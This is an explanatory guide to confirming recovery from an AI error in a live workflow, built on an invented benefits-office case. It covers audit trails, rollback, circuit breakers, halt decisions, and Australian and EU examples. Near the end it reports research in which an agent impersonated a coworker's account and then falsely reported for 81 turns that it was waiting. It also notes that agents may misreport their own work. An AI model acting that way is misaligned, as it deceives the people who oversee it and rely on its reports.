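# Confirming that an AI-caused error in a live workflow has been fixed: audit trails, rollback and restarting automation

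## Three things that must be put right after an AI error

Many organisations now leave clerical work to AI systems. These systems read letters, invoices and forms, copy figures into databases, and in some workflows approve claims or order payments. The AI component is the model together with its prompts, tools, memory and surrounding code, as it acts in the workflow. When it makes a mistake, the process around it usually continues. Staff work from the incorrect records, other programs copy them, and payments go out. Recovery therefore involves much more than correcting the AI, and two people who both call the error "fixed" can mean different things.

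In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI component to read claimants' letters and write monthly income into 1,000 case records every working day. A member of staff changes the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every letter, and the component starts to misread some fortnightly incomes as monthly. A claimant who earns 600 a fortnight earns 1,300 a month (600 × 26 ÷ 12), but the case record now holds 600. The office pays more to people who earn less, so it overpays these claimants. Nobody notices for 12 working days. By then the component has written 12,000 records, staff have edited 3,100 of them, and payments have gone out. The office does not know how many of the 12,000 are wrong.

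Those 12 working days are the incident window, which runs from the first possible wrong output to when somebody stops the component. An affected record is any record that is wrong because of the error, whether the component wrote the wrong value itself or someone derived it from a wrong one. A downstream effect is anything done based on an affected record, such as a payment, a letter or a copy in another system.

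### What "fixed" can mean

People can reasonably call an AI error "fixed" in three senses, none of which implies the others. The engineer who puts the old prompt back will call it fixed once the component reads fortnightly wages properly. The database team will call it fixed when the case records hold the right incomes. The claimant, who has had a wrong payment and perhaps a wrong letter, will not call it fixed until the office has sorted those out.

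If the engineer restores the prompt on the thirteenth day and does nothing else, new letters are processed correctly, but the wrong incomes already in the database feed the next payment run. If the database team corrects every record but the new prompt stays in service, the next morning's 1,000 letters add more wrong incomes. Even after both the component and the database are fixed, the overpayments are still in claimants' bank accounts, and a housing department that copied the income figures last week still has the old ones. An office under pressure may also deal with the effects first, writing off the overpayments and apologising to everyone concerned, and then calculate next month's payments from the same 600 wrong incomes.

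Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They surveyed research on agents (AI systems that act through tools over many steps) that update their own memory, skills and workflow rules, and warn that "a blocked event, a repaired active object, and repaired descendants are different outcomes". In the benefits office, a supervisor who stops one wrong payment blocks an event. Correcting the income in the case record repairs an object. The descendants are whatever was produced from the wrong income figure: an entitlement calculation, a case summary and the housing department's copy. In a pool of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping bad information out and containing its effects, but little on repairing descendants. They also point out that a repair can cover only the descendants somebody has found, so a recovery claim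 should list those and any that remain out of reach.

Their survey adds a complication for AI components with a memory. Such a component may have saved a mistaken note that a certain claimant earns 600 a month. If it goes on using that note after the engineer restores the old prompt, it will still be wrong even though its instructions are right.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people must be able to rely on, distinguished failures, errors and faults long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to such a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant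 for a long time until something activates it.

These form a chain, because one system's failure is a fault for the next. In everyday speech, "AI error" covers the whole chain. The changed prompt is a fault in the AI component. It stays dormant while letters about monthly salaries come in. It becomes active when a letter about fortnightly wages arrives and the component treats 600 as a monthly figure, which is an error in its working state. When the component writes 600 to the case record, it has failed. For the case system, that write is an external fault, and it leaves an error in the database, possibly for weeks. When the payment run uses that figure, the office has failed the claimant.

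Avižienis and colleagues accordingly separate error handling, which clears wrong values out of the state, from fault handling, which keeps the fault from acting again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how often error handling alone would fall short. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, tracing each failure back to the earliest fault that led to it. Restoring the agents' own state to just before that fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The agents tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never cleared out the wrong state completely.

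These are a model's judgements based on logs, and nobody reran the agents to check them. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system. A live benefits office would probably get worse results, because restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment that the bank has already made.

### What data repair adds to incident response

Security teams have an established routine for incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61 revision 3, describes containment, eradication and recovery. Containment keeps the incident from spreading. Eradication removes what caused it and what would let it return, such as malware or an unpatched weakness. Recovery brings systems back to normal operation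 and confirms that they work. Recovery can begin while the response is still going on, but the organisation should remedy the root cause before putting a restored system into production, and check that the restoration is correct and adequate before the system goes back online.

An AI that misreads letters falls outside the formal scope of this guidance, which covers events that threaten information "without lawful authority" or that break laws or security policies. The benefits office's component was authorized to write those incomes. The sequence still carries over well enough, but the standard approach to recovery (clean backups, rebuilt machines and replaced files) is a problem because it assumes that a good earlier state exists and that going back to it loses little.

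The benefits office has no such state. Last night's backup contains the wrong incomes. A backup from before the prompt change lacks everything written since, including the component's correct incomes and all 3,100 staff edits. The office needs the target state, which is what the records would hold had the error not happened, with all valid later changes kept. It can be hard to tell which changes are valid. If a caseworker corrected a claimant's address on the fifth day, the new address belongs in the target state. If the same caseworker granted a hardship supplement on the sixth day because the income looked like 600, the supplement probably does not belong there, but someone has to decide whether to keep it.

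The target state has never been stored, so the office has to work it out, and rollback (returning data to an earlier state) can supply only part of it. Repairing the database does not change the money or the letters, which require compensation, a new action that offsets one already completed.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds the incident routine into agents. After each tool use, the agent checks its surroundings against plain-language rules, such as whether a sensitive file now sits in an unprotected folder. If a rule matches, the agent contains the damage, restores a safe state, and only then deals with the cause by writing a new rule that blocks similar plans. In tests on three kinds of agent, detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

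The cause comes last in this scheme and second in NIST's. Leaving it until last does no harm in *AIR*, because the agent abandons its task after the repair, so the fault can't cause more errors before it is fixed. The benefits office can also start correcting records before it understands the prompt, provided that it has stopped the component. Otherwise, staff would be correcting old records while new wrong ones arrived. The office's error is also 12 days old, and other people have done work based on it, a problem that Xiao and colleagues mostly avoid by checking after every step.

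### How AI errors differ from ordinary software bugs

A conventional program with a unit mistake can also write plausible wrong numbers, so the difference is partly one of degree. But such a bug would typically affect every fortnightly income, and a programmer could tell from the code which records were affected. The benefits office's AI component misreads only some fortnightly incomes, perhaps depending on how the claimant phrased the letter, and nobody can tell from the prompt which ones it will misread.

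The wrong values also look plausible. A monthly income of 600 is a positive number in the correct field and within the range of real incomes, so it will pass any format check. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema (a formal description of the fields an answer must contain), then compared each returned value with the correct one. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, met the schema about 99% of the time, but only about 80% of its values were exactly right. The best accuracy for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 67.2% on text from scanned and other PDF documents. The scoring was strict ("United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American"), and the models, from early 2026 or before, ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at a minimum.

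Newer systems do better, though not on everything. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many extraction products now score above 95% on older benchmarks. On 100 artificial documents that the researchers designed to be hard, the best system, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, got 61% entirely right. The researchers work for the maker of one of the other products they tested. Systems repeatedly had trouble applying a document's own definitions, a problem similar to misreading "income" in a letter where it means two weeks' pay. Writing to a database is also difficult. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) set agents 420 office tasks and required both the reply and the resulting database to be right. Across 124 combinations of model and software, the pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%.

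Ordinary monitoring is a poor way to check any of this. In the tests reported in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), every document pipeline returned well-formed output on every document, including pipelines that had lost information about which requirements the author had emphasised. Health checks and schema validators would have passed them all. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a database query that runs without errors but groups the data by the wrong key, which gives the user an answer they have little reason to doubt.

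Repeating the error in order to study it can also be difficult, because the same letter can produce different outputs on different occasions. This can happen even at "temperature zero", the setting at which a model normally picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. A change in batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly alters the rounding and so the scores, and if two tokens were nearly level, the model may pick the other one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave a different output from the 58th token on when a fixed prompt ran in a batch of eight identical prompts instead of alone. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same output as the solo run. This is a single case, so it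 doesn't show how often such differences occur.

So if the benefits office feeds a suspect letter through again and gets 1,300, that is weak evidence of what the component wrote the first time. The difficulty is partly an old one. Avižienis and colleagues called faults that nobody can reliably reproduce "elusive", and thought that most of the development faults left in large, complex software were elusive.

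Retrying is also less safe. Conventional systems guard against double payment with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving system carries it out only once. As Wang and colleagues note, an agent that retries writes its request anew, and if the software derives the key from the wording, a reworded request gets a new key and the bank may pay twice. The agent may also misreport its own work, so its message that all the records are now correct does not prove that they are.

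### The order of the work

The office first contains the error by stopping the component, or at least the part that handles incomes, and holding any payment that relies on a record from the incident window. Before anyone changes anything else, it saves both versions of the prompt, the logs, the letters, and a copy of the current records as evidence. Chen and colleagues put this step before any deletion because a hasty repair can destroy traces that investigators need. The office then makes a rough diagnosis, enough to date the prompt change and identify which kinds of letter are at risk.

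After that the work divides, and three groups can proceed side by side:

- Engineers repair the component and test it.
- A records team finds the affected records, corrects them, and checks the corrections against the letters.
- Caseworkers trace the downstream effects and deal first with those that get worse by the day.

The groups depend on one another. Letters that the records team has confirmed were misread make good test cases for the engineers, and the search for affected records may widen or narrow as the engineers diagnose the fault more precisely. Caseworkers can warn claimants straight away, but they cannot settle the size of an overpayment until the record behind it is correct.

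The office can restart the component in stages once the engineers' tests have gone well, even if some overpayments have not yet been recovered or written off. If the component both reads and writes case records, the office has to keep it away from any that are still in doubt. The office can close the incident only after all three groups have finished and there is a written list of the records whose correct value nobody could establish.

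## Deciding whether to stop the automation, and how much of it

When a caseworker at the invented benefits office first notices a wrong income, nobody knows the cause or how many other records are wrong. Another 1,000 letters will arrive in the morning, so the office has to decide whether to stop all or part of the automation before it has a diagnosis.

| Degree of stopping | What it protects | What it costs |
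|---|---|---|
| Full halt: the component neither reads nor writes | Everything the component can touch, including its own memory | All 1,000 letters a day wait, and engineers can no longer watch the fault in action |
| Halt of writes: the component reads letters, but its answers go to a holding file | The case records | The records go out of date unless staff enter the incomes themselves |
| Halt for one class: letters about fortnightly pay go to staff | The cases that the office believes are at risk | Little staff time, but any errors outside the class continue |
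| Human approval of every output | The records, as far as reviewers notice the errors | A reviewer's time on every letter |
| Fallback to manual work, alongside a halt | The service to claimants | More staff time per record, and staff make mistakes too |

Stopping the component from writing to the case records is often the best first move, because it protects the records and staff can undo it in minutes. The component keeps producing answers, which engineers can compare with the letters. But it may still be able to send emails or save notes to its memory, and somebody has to switch those off separately.

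Stopping the automation for one class of case causes little disruption, provided that someone can identify the cases in that class. If the office asks the component to set aside letters about fortnightly pay, the component will miss the ones it misreads as monthly, which are the ones that need correcting. A search for the word "fortnight" will miss a claimant who is paid "every other Friday". Human approval can also miss the error, because a hurried reviewer who sees 600 in the letter and 600 on the screen will probably click "approve". The reviewer is more likely to catch the error if the screen first asks how often the claimant is paid.

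The office also has to pause the programs that use the component's output. If it halts the component in the afternoon but lets the midnight payment run go ahead, it will still pay people based on 12 days of doubtful income figures. The job that prints decision letters and the nightly copy to the housing department also run on timers. Staff need a list of everything that reads the income field, and should first pause whatever runs soonest, if necessary before they pause the component itself.

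When an office switches to manual work, processing delays can trigger automatic penalties for missed deadlines. In New Zealand, a new law required some people on benefits to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. More of them replied on paper than the government had expected, and the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reported that some had their payments wrongly suspended because of the delays in processing. An office that halts its AI will probably have a backlog too, although no AI error caused the one in New Zealand. Until staff catch up, the office should also pause any penalty for missing a deadline.

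### A break-even rule

Manual work costs more and produces errors of its own, so stopping pays only if the component is sufficiently worse than the staff who would replace it. Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *m* the manual error rate, *C* the average cost of an error, and *h* the extra cost of handling a record by hand. Errors cost the office *a* × *C* per record with the component and *m* × *C* without it. It should stop when the difference is greater than the extra handling cost:

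(*a* − *m*) × *C* > *h*, which is the same as *a* > *m* + *h* ÷ *C*

Suppose manual handling costs the office £4 more per record, an error costs £60, and staff get 2% of records wrong. The threshold is then 2% + 4 ÷ 60, or 8.7%. If an error costs £400, the threshold falls to 3%. The cost of an error is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and an office that counts only its own staff time will set it too low. The calculation covers only future errors, because the office has to repair the existing records whether or not it stops the automation.

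The same arithmetic works for human approval. If the component gets 10% of records wrong and each error costs £60, leaving it on costs £6 per record. Manual work costs £5.20, which is the extra £4 plus £1.20 for a 2% error rate. If a review costs £2 and catches seven errors in ten, approval costs £3.80, the cheapest of the three. If reviewers catch only three in ten, approval costs £6.20, more than leaving the component on without review. The office can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the review queue.

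It should also apply the rule to each class of case separately. If one letter in five were about fortnightly pay and all the errors were in those letters, an overall error rate of 10% would mean 50% in that class and zero elsewhere. Handling just that class by hand would prevent the same errors for an extra £800 a day instead of £4,000.

### Deciding from a small sample

On the first day, the office does not know the AI's error rate, so staff compare 20 randomly chosen recent records with the letters and find 2 wrong. That is 10%, slightly above the 8.7% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Even if staff had found no errors, the interval would have reached 17%, and the office still couldn't have ruled out a rate above the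 threshold.

Leaving a faulty component on would cost the office more than switching to manual work unnecessarily. Switching wastes £4,600 a day if the true error rate is 1%, while leaving the component on wastes £14,000 a day if the rate is 32%. If each error costs £400, these losses rise to £8,000 and £116,000 a day.

An organisation that cared only about average cost would use its best estimate of the error rate and ignore the ends of the interval, because in this formula the cost rises in a straight line with the rate. Acting on the upper end can still be reasonable if the errors can't be undone, if they fall on people who gain nothing from the automation, or if the stop can be short, as it usually can be at first. A one-day halt costs this office at most £5,200, and only if the component is making no errors. In that day, staff might check another 180 records, bringing the total to 200.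 If 20 of those are wrong, the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%. This still includes the threshold, but wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing would now cost at most about £3,800 a day, so the choice matters less.

Acting on the upper end every time would be a bad policy, because the office would have to halt almost any system it had only just begun to check. If staff have checked three records and found nothing wrong, the upper end is still 71%. The sample also has to be random, because twenty records found through complaints would make the component look worse than it is.

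### When stopping does harm

If the benefits office freezes payments while it checks incomes, some claimants won't be able to pay their rent. The break-even rule can account for this by adding the cost of delay to the cost of manual handling. If staff can't keep up and the wait costs claimants an average of £10 per record, the 8.7% threshold rises to 25%.

An average hides the worst cases, though, and the office can often avoid the harm by making a provisional payment while it holds a doubtful one. It can pay each claimant the last amount it calculated before the incident window, tell them that the amount is provisional, and settle the difference later. New claimants have no earlier amount, so staff should read their letters first.

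A clinic that uses AI to sort referrals by urgency has a harder problem, because an urgent referral may be waiting unread. Clinicians could skim every referral for danger signs, then use the AI's ranking only to decide which of the rest to read next. In either case, someone has to track daily who is waiting and for how long. The New Zealand ministry could not say how many people the wrongful suspensions had affected, or for how long, because the information was in individual client files.

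The decision to pause also depends on whether the automated step gives people something or takes it away. Pausing a step that cancels benefits lets people keep what they have, so it requires much less evidence than pausing a step that pays benefits.

### Automatic triggers and the authority to stop

Nobody noticed the invented office's error for 12 working days, so the office would benefit from software that can stop the component automatically. The standard device is a circuit breaker, which cuts off a failing service once its errors pass a set level. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives example settings in which the breaker trips when half the requests in 60 seconds fail, or after five timeouts in a row, and then tests every 30 seconds whether the service has recovered.

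These settings suit a database that has gone down. In the benefits office every request succeeds, so the breaker would never trip. If some other alarm tripped it, the test 30 seconds later would succeed and put the component back in service, so a stop for wrong data should hold until a person releases it.

Automatic fallbacks need similar care. AWS suggests switching to another model when the first is unavailable, but a second model given the same altered prompt may misread the same letters. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* sensibly advises classifying a failure before attempting recovery. But it also recommends "self-healing" responses, including prompt refinement, which could change the faulty prompt before anyone has examined it.

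Triggers for wrong data have to check the data itself. Some test invariants, conditions that correct data must meet. The office could make the component record the amount and frequency of pay separately, then test that the monthly income follows from them. This would catch a conversion error, but not a wrongly recorded frequency. Other triggers detect unusual volumes. A claimant whose recorded income changes from 1,300 to 600 appears to have lost more than half of it, which happens to a few people every day. If the number of such falls triples the day after somebody edits a prompt, the office has enough reason to halt writes. Sometimes the cause will be legitimate, such as a large employer cutting everyone's hours, so an automatic trigger should use a stop that is easy to undo and alert a person to decide whether to go further.

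The person responsible for stopping the automation needs the authority to order a full halt at any hour without first proving what went wrong. Restarting can require approval from someone more senior. The power to stop should not rest solely with the person who changed the prompt, or with a manager whose targets depend on the number of letters processed.

Stopping can itself destroy evidence, because restarting a server clears its working memory and scheduled clean-up jobs go on deleting old logs. Whoever orders the stop should note the exact time, which ends the incident window, and suspend automatic deletion. Along with the prompts, logs, letters and records, engineers should first save what a restart or an edit could wipe:

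- the queue of unread letters and any tasks in progress
- the component's saved memory
- the exact model version and settings

Tasks in progress matter because the component may have written a new income but not yet recalculated the entitlement. If the copying will take hours, the office should halt writes first.

### Australia's pause of automated cancellations

Australia had to decide whether to stop part of a national welfare system that was automated but did not use machine learning. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who persistently miss appointments or other required tasks can lose their income support. Until April 2022, the law said officials must reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in each person's circumstances. But nobody changed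 the software, and according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse.

External lawyers raised the problem with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning. The final advice arrived in September 2024. The Ombudsman was not sure that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but found that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft. By waiting, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk on to job seekers.

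The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 985 unlawful decisions had affected 964 people by the time of the pause. Each cancellation cost a person four weeks of income support. By December 2025, the government had repaid 604 of those affected an average of about A$1,445. With errors that expensive, even before counting hardship, the break-even threshold would be barely above the manual error rate unless manual handling were also very expensive.

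The first pause was also too narrow. It applied to cancellations under one provision of social security law, and 45 more people then received automated cancellations under another. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024 and two more kinds of decision in March 2025. Its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* reported a further, precautionary pause from July 2025. The department was also strengthening its checks that the pauses were working.

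The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations under the first provision stay paused until DEWR's secretary was satisfied that the department had corrected the errors and could ensure lawful decisions. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised not to restart reductions or cancellations "unless and until it can be clearly demonstrated" that the process complied with the law, and said that human decision-makers would become a key part of the process. Duggan (2026), the department's secretary, set out a staged return in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* and made the first stage conditional on assurance work and system testing.

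Two parts resumed on 26 October 2026: cancellations for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse work. DEWR expects the rest, including the provision behind the 964 cases, to resume in early 2027.

Welfare and legal groups that sit on DEWR's reference group objected to the restart. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said DEWR had not adequately shown how its processes dealt with unlawful decisions. The rules now back in force led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. One difficulty is that the restart depended on the secretary being satisfied, so DEWR was judging its own work.

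### Duties to stop under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit duty to stop, but the duty does not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, which according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* include AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. An office might argue that a component that only copies incomes is not high-risk, but that would be harder to argue if the component also proposed how much to pay.

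The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

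The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under paragraph 5, a deployer must suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. This threshold is low, closer to acting on the upper end of the interval than to waiting for proof. The wording applies less clearly if staff caused the problem by changing a prompt against the provider's instructions, but the deployer has then already broken its duty to follow them.

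If a provider has reason to think that its system breaches the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to tell deployers. If the system presents the kind of risk that triggers suspension, the provider must also investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authorities.

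The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until 2030, a benefits office in an EU country that put its component into service today might therefore have no duty under Article 26(5) to suspend it, though data protection and social security law already apply.

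## What the audit trail must record

Once the invented benefits office has halted its component and saved the logs, staff have to work out what happened to 12,000 case records. They will want to know:

- which records the component changed while it ran on the new prompt
- which letter each value came from
- what each record held before the change
- who or what approved the change
- which payments, letters and other systems used the new value

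An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of who or what took each action, the inputs used, and what changed. The office has to set one up before anything goes wrong, because staff can often only guess at details that nobody recorded at the time.

### One complete log entry

On day 3 of the incident window, the component reads a letter from an invented claimant whose new job pays 600 a fortnight. The case record holds 1,150 a month from an earlier job. The component replaces this with 600, although the right figure is 1,300. A log that supports recovery would hold an entry like this one:

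| Field | Invented entry | Use in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; day 3, 10:42:07 | Puts events in order and exposes gaps |
| Record and field | Case 4417, monthly income | Identifies what changed |
| Value before | 1,150 (record version 6) | Shows what the component replaced |
| Value after | 600 (record version 7) | Shows what later steps may have used |
| Source document | Letter 3098, second scan, with a fingerprint of the file | Lets staff check the value against the same page |
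| Model, prompt and tools | Exact model version; prompt 15; document reader 4.1; case-system connector 2.3 | Finds everything the new prompt touched |
| Tool call 1 and result | Read letter 3098; the reader returned text, saved as file 3098-T | Shows what the model received |
| Tool call 2 and result | Set income to 600; the case system accepted | Shows that the change took effect |
| Approval | None; office rule 8 lets the component write incomes unreviewed | Shows who or what allowed the change |
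| Fingerprints | Previous entry 180; this entry 860 | Exposes later changes to the log |

The audit trail should record the old value as well as the new one. Many application logs keep only the new value, so staff could see that the component wrote 600 but not whether it had replaced 1,150, another 600 or an empty field. The saved input text helps engineers find the cause of an error. If the document reader had turned "600 a fortnight" into "600 a month", for example, they would need to repair the reader, not the prompt. The trail should also include the model's exact version, because a provider may update a model without changing its public name.

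If a person approves the change, the audit trail must record what they saw on the screen as well as their name and the time, to show whether they could have noticed the error. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging AI agents, includes this record of the approver's screen. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

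Changes to the component need their own entries. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts configuration changes, approvals and waivers in the same log as technical events. In the benefits office, the entry for the prompt change would hold the old and new wording, who made the change and why, and the time, which marks the start of the incident window.

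Programs that use a record should log which version they read. If the payment run logs that it used version 7 of case 4417, staff can search for every payment based on that version and start tracing derived records from there.

Separate, named fields also make searches more precise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for a particular safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the relevant field returned only the correct one. They wrote the failures and the searches themselves, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than their plain log.

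### When a fact was true, and when the database held it

The claimant in case 4417 started the new job on day 1, the component processed the letter on day 3, and a caseworker corrected the income on day 15. A single "last changed" date cannot record all three dates. A bitemporal record stores both the period when a fact applied in the world and the period when the database held it. In the table, each period includes its first day but not its last.

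| Monthly income | Applied from | Applied until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | Before day 1 | No end date | Before day 1 | Day 3 |
| 1,150 | Before day 1 | Day 1 | Day 3 | Still there |
| 600 | Day 1 | No end date | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| 1,300 | Day 1 | No end date | Day 15 | Still there |

Suppose a caseworker asks what the office believed on day 8 about the claimant's income that day. The database had two of these rows on day 8: 1,150 until day 1, and 600 from day 1 onwards. Only the second applied on day 8, so the answer is 600. If the caseworker asks what the office now believes about day 8, the database uses the rows it holds today and returns 1,300. The first answer explains why the office paid what it did, and the office needs the second to calculate what it should have paid.

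The same table distinguishes the AI's error from ordinary delay. On day 2 the database still held 1,150, although the claimant was already earning 1,300, so a payment calculated that day was too high. The component had not yet read the letter, so it did not cause that error. If the office blamed the AI for every wrong payment in the incident window, it would overstate the damage and might send the claimant the wrong explanation.

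The standard for SQL, the most common database language, has covered both kinds of time since 2011. But older case systems often overwrite values, and adding two-time records to them can be a substantial project. An office that cannot do this for every field could start with the fields that determine payments.

### Protecting the log from later changes

A log loses much of its value if someone can edit it unnoticed, even by accident. For example, a clean-up script that replaces 600 with 1,300 throughout the database might also change the log, destroying the evidence of what the component wrote.

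The basic protection is append-only storage, in which programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Some storage systems enforce this rule with a write-once setting that blocks changes until a chosen date, even by an administrator. If an entry contains a mistake, staff correct it by adding another.

Hash chaining reveals any change that gets past this protection. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and each log entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, which was designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In the simplified example here, each fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the income and seven times the previous fingerprint, starting from 100.

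| Entry | Income written | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 1,480 | 100 | 1,480 + 7 × 100 = 2,180 | 180 |
| 48,213 | 600 | 180 | 600 + 7 × 180 = 1,860 | 860 |
| 48,214 | 925 | 860 | 925 + 7 × 860 = 6,945 | 945 |

If someone changes the 600 in the middle entry to 1,300, the calculation gives 2,560 and the fingerprint becomes 560. That no longer matches the stored 860. If the person replaces the 860 too, the next entry still contains the old fingerprint, and recalculating it gives 845 instead of 945. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite every later entry. (The toy rule itself is easy to fool, because an income of 1,600 gives the same last three digits as 600.)

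Someone who controls the whole log can do that rewriting. The last entry is even easier to alter because no entry follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, a plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final entry each time. They fixed this by also sealing entries in batches. A simpler precaution is to send the latest entry number and fingerprint every hour to someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor. If anyone then rewrites or cuts off the log before that point, it will no longer match the auditor's copy.

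The researchers also publish fingerprints on a public blockchain, so that organisations in a dispute do not have to trust each other's servers. They accept that this is unnecessary for internal audits, where a hash chain on write-once storage is enough.

The AI component should have no permission to write to the log. Instead, a separate program can pass each request from the component to its tools and record both the request and the result. The component then cannot omit an action from the log or describe it favourably, unless it can reach the case system another way, such as through an old password left in its settings.

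### What an intact log does not prove

The entry for case 4417 could pass every fingerprint check even though the income in it was wrong. The chain protects the accurate record that the component wrote 600, but it can't confirm what the claimant earns. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agents' stored data in general, noting that integrity checks can confirm that an item is intact, but its correctness depends on its meaning and where it came from.

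An unbroken chain also does not prove that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recording program never enters the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their guarantees for this reason. The office can look for omissions by comparing the log with the case system's count. If the case system counted 12,000 income changes by the component and the log holds 11,940, staff have 60 changes to explain. The comparison works only if the case system keeps its own count, and equal totals could still hide one missing entry and one duplicate.

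A log also records the order of events, which isn't enough to establish what caused an error. If wrong incomes begin an hour after someone edits the prompt, and the office installed a new document reader that same morning, either change could be the cause. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit and leave questions of cause and responsibility to people who know the context. Engineers can test both changes by running saved letters through each combination of old and new prompt and reader.

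### The agent's own account

An agent's account of its work differs from a system log because the agent writes it from whatever is in its context, which may include its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A log of the tool calls would show the renamed account and the actual recipient, but from the agent's messages alone it would seem that the coworker was just slow to reply.

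The agent's closing message may not come from the agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of another agent system, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. They found this by searching the text of the raw logs, so it does not depend on the model judgements behind their other results.

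The benefits office can keep the agent's explanations, labelled as clues, but should not copy them into the field for a tool's result. If the agent reports that it has updated case 4417, the evidence is the case system's reply and the value in the record afterwards. Tests of how accurately agents report their own work are relevant to later checks of the records, but the log should not depend on that accuracy.

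### When logs are missing or incomplete

An office may discover during an incident that its log holds only times and error messages. Ojewale and colleagues note that version information is often scattered across configuration files, software release records and email threads. Other systems may also hold traces of what happened to the data.

| Substitute | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
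| The database's own change log | Old and new values, the time and the account that made the change | Many systems keep it for only a few days; a shared account mixes staff edits with the component's |
| Nightly backups | What each record held at the end of the day | They miss a value that somebody replaced the same day |
| Message queue, which holds tasks until a program is ready | Which letters reached the component, and when | Many queues delete messages soon after delivery |
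| Recipients' copies | What the office sent to the bank, the housing department or the claimant | They cover only the fields and cases sent |
| The model provider's records | Times of requests, and sometimes the model version | The office may have no right to see them, or the provider may have deleted them |
| Release records and emails | When someone intended to change the prompt | The live prompt may have differed |

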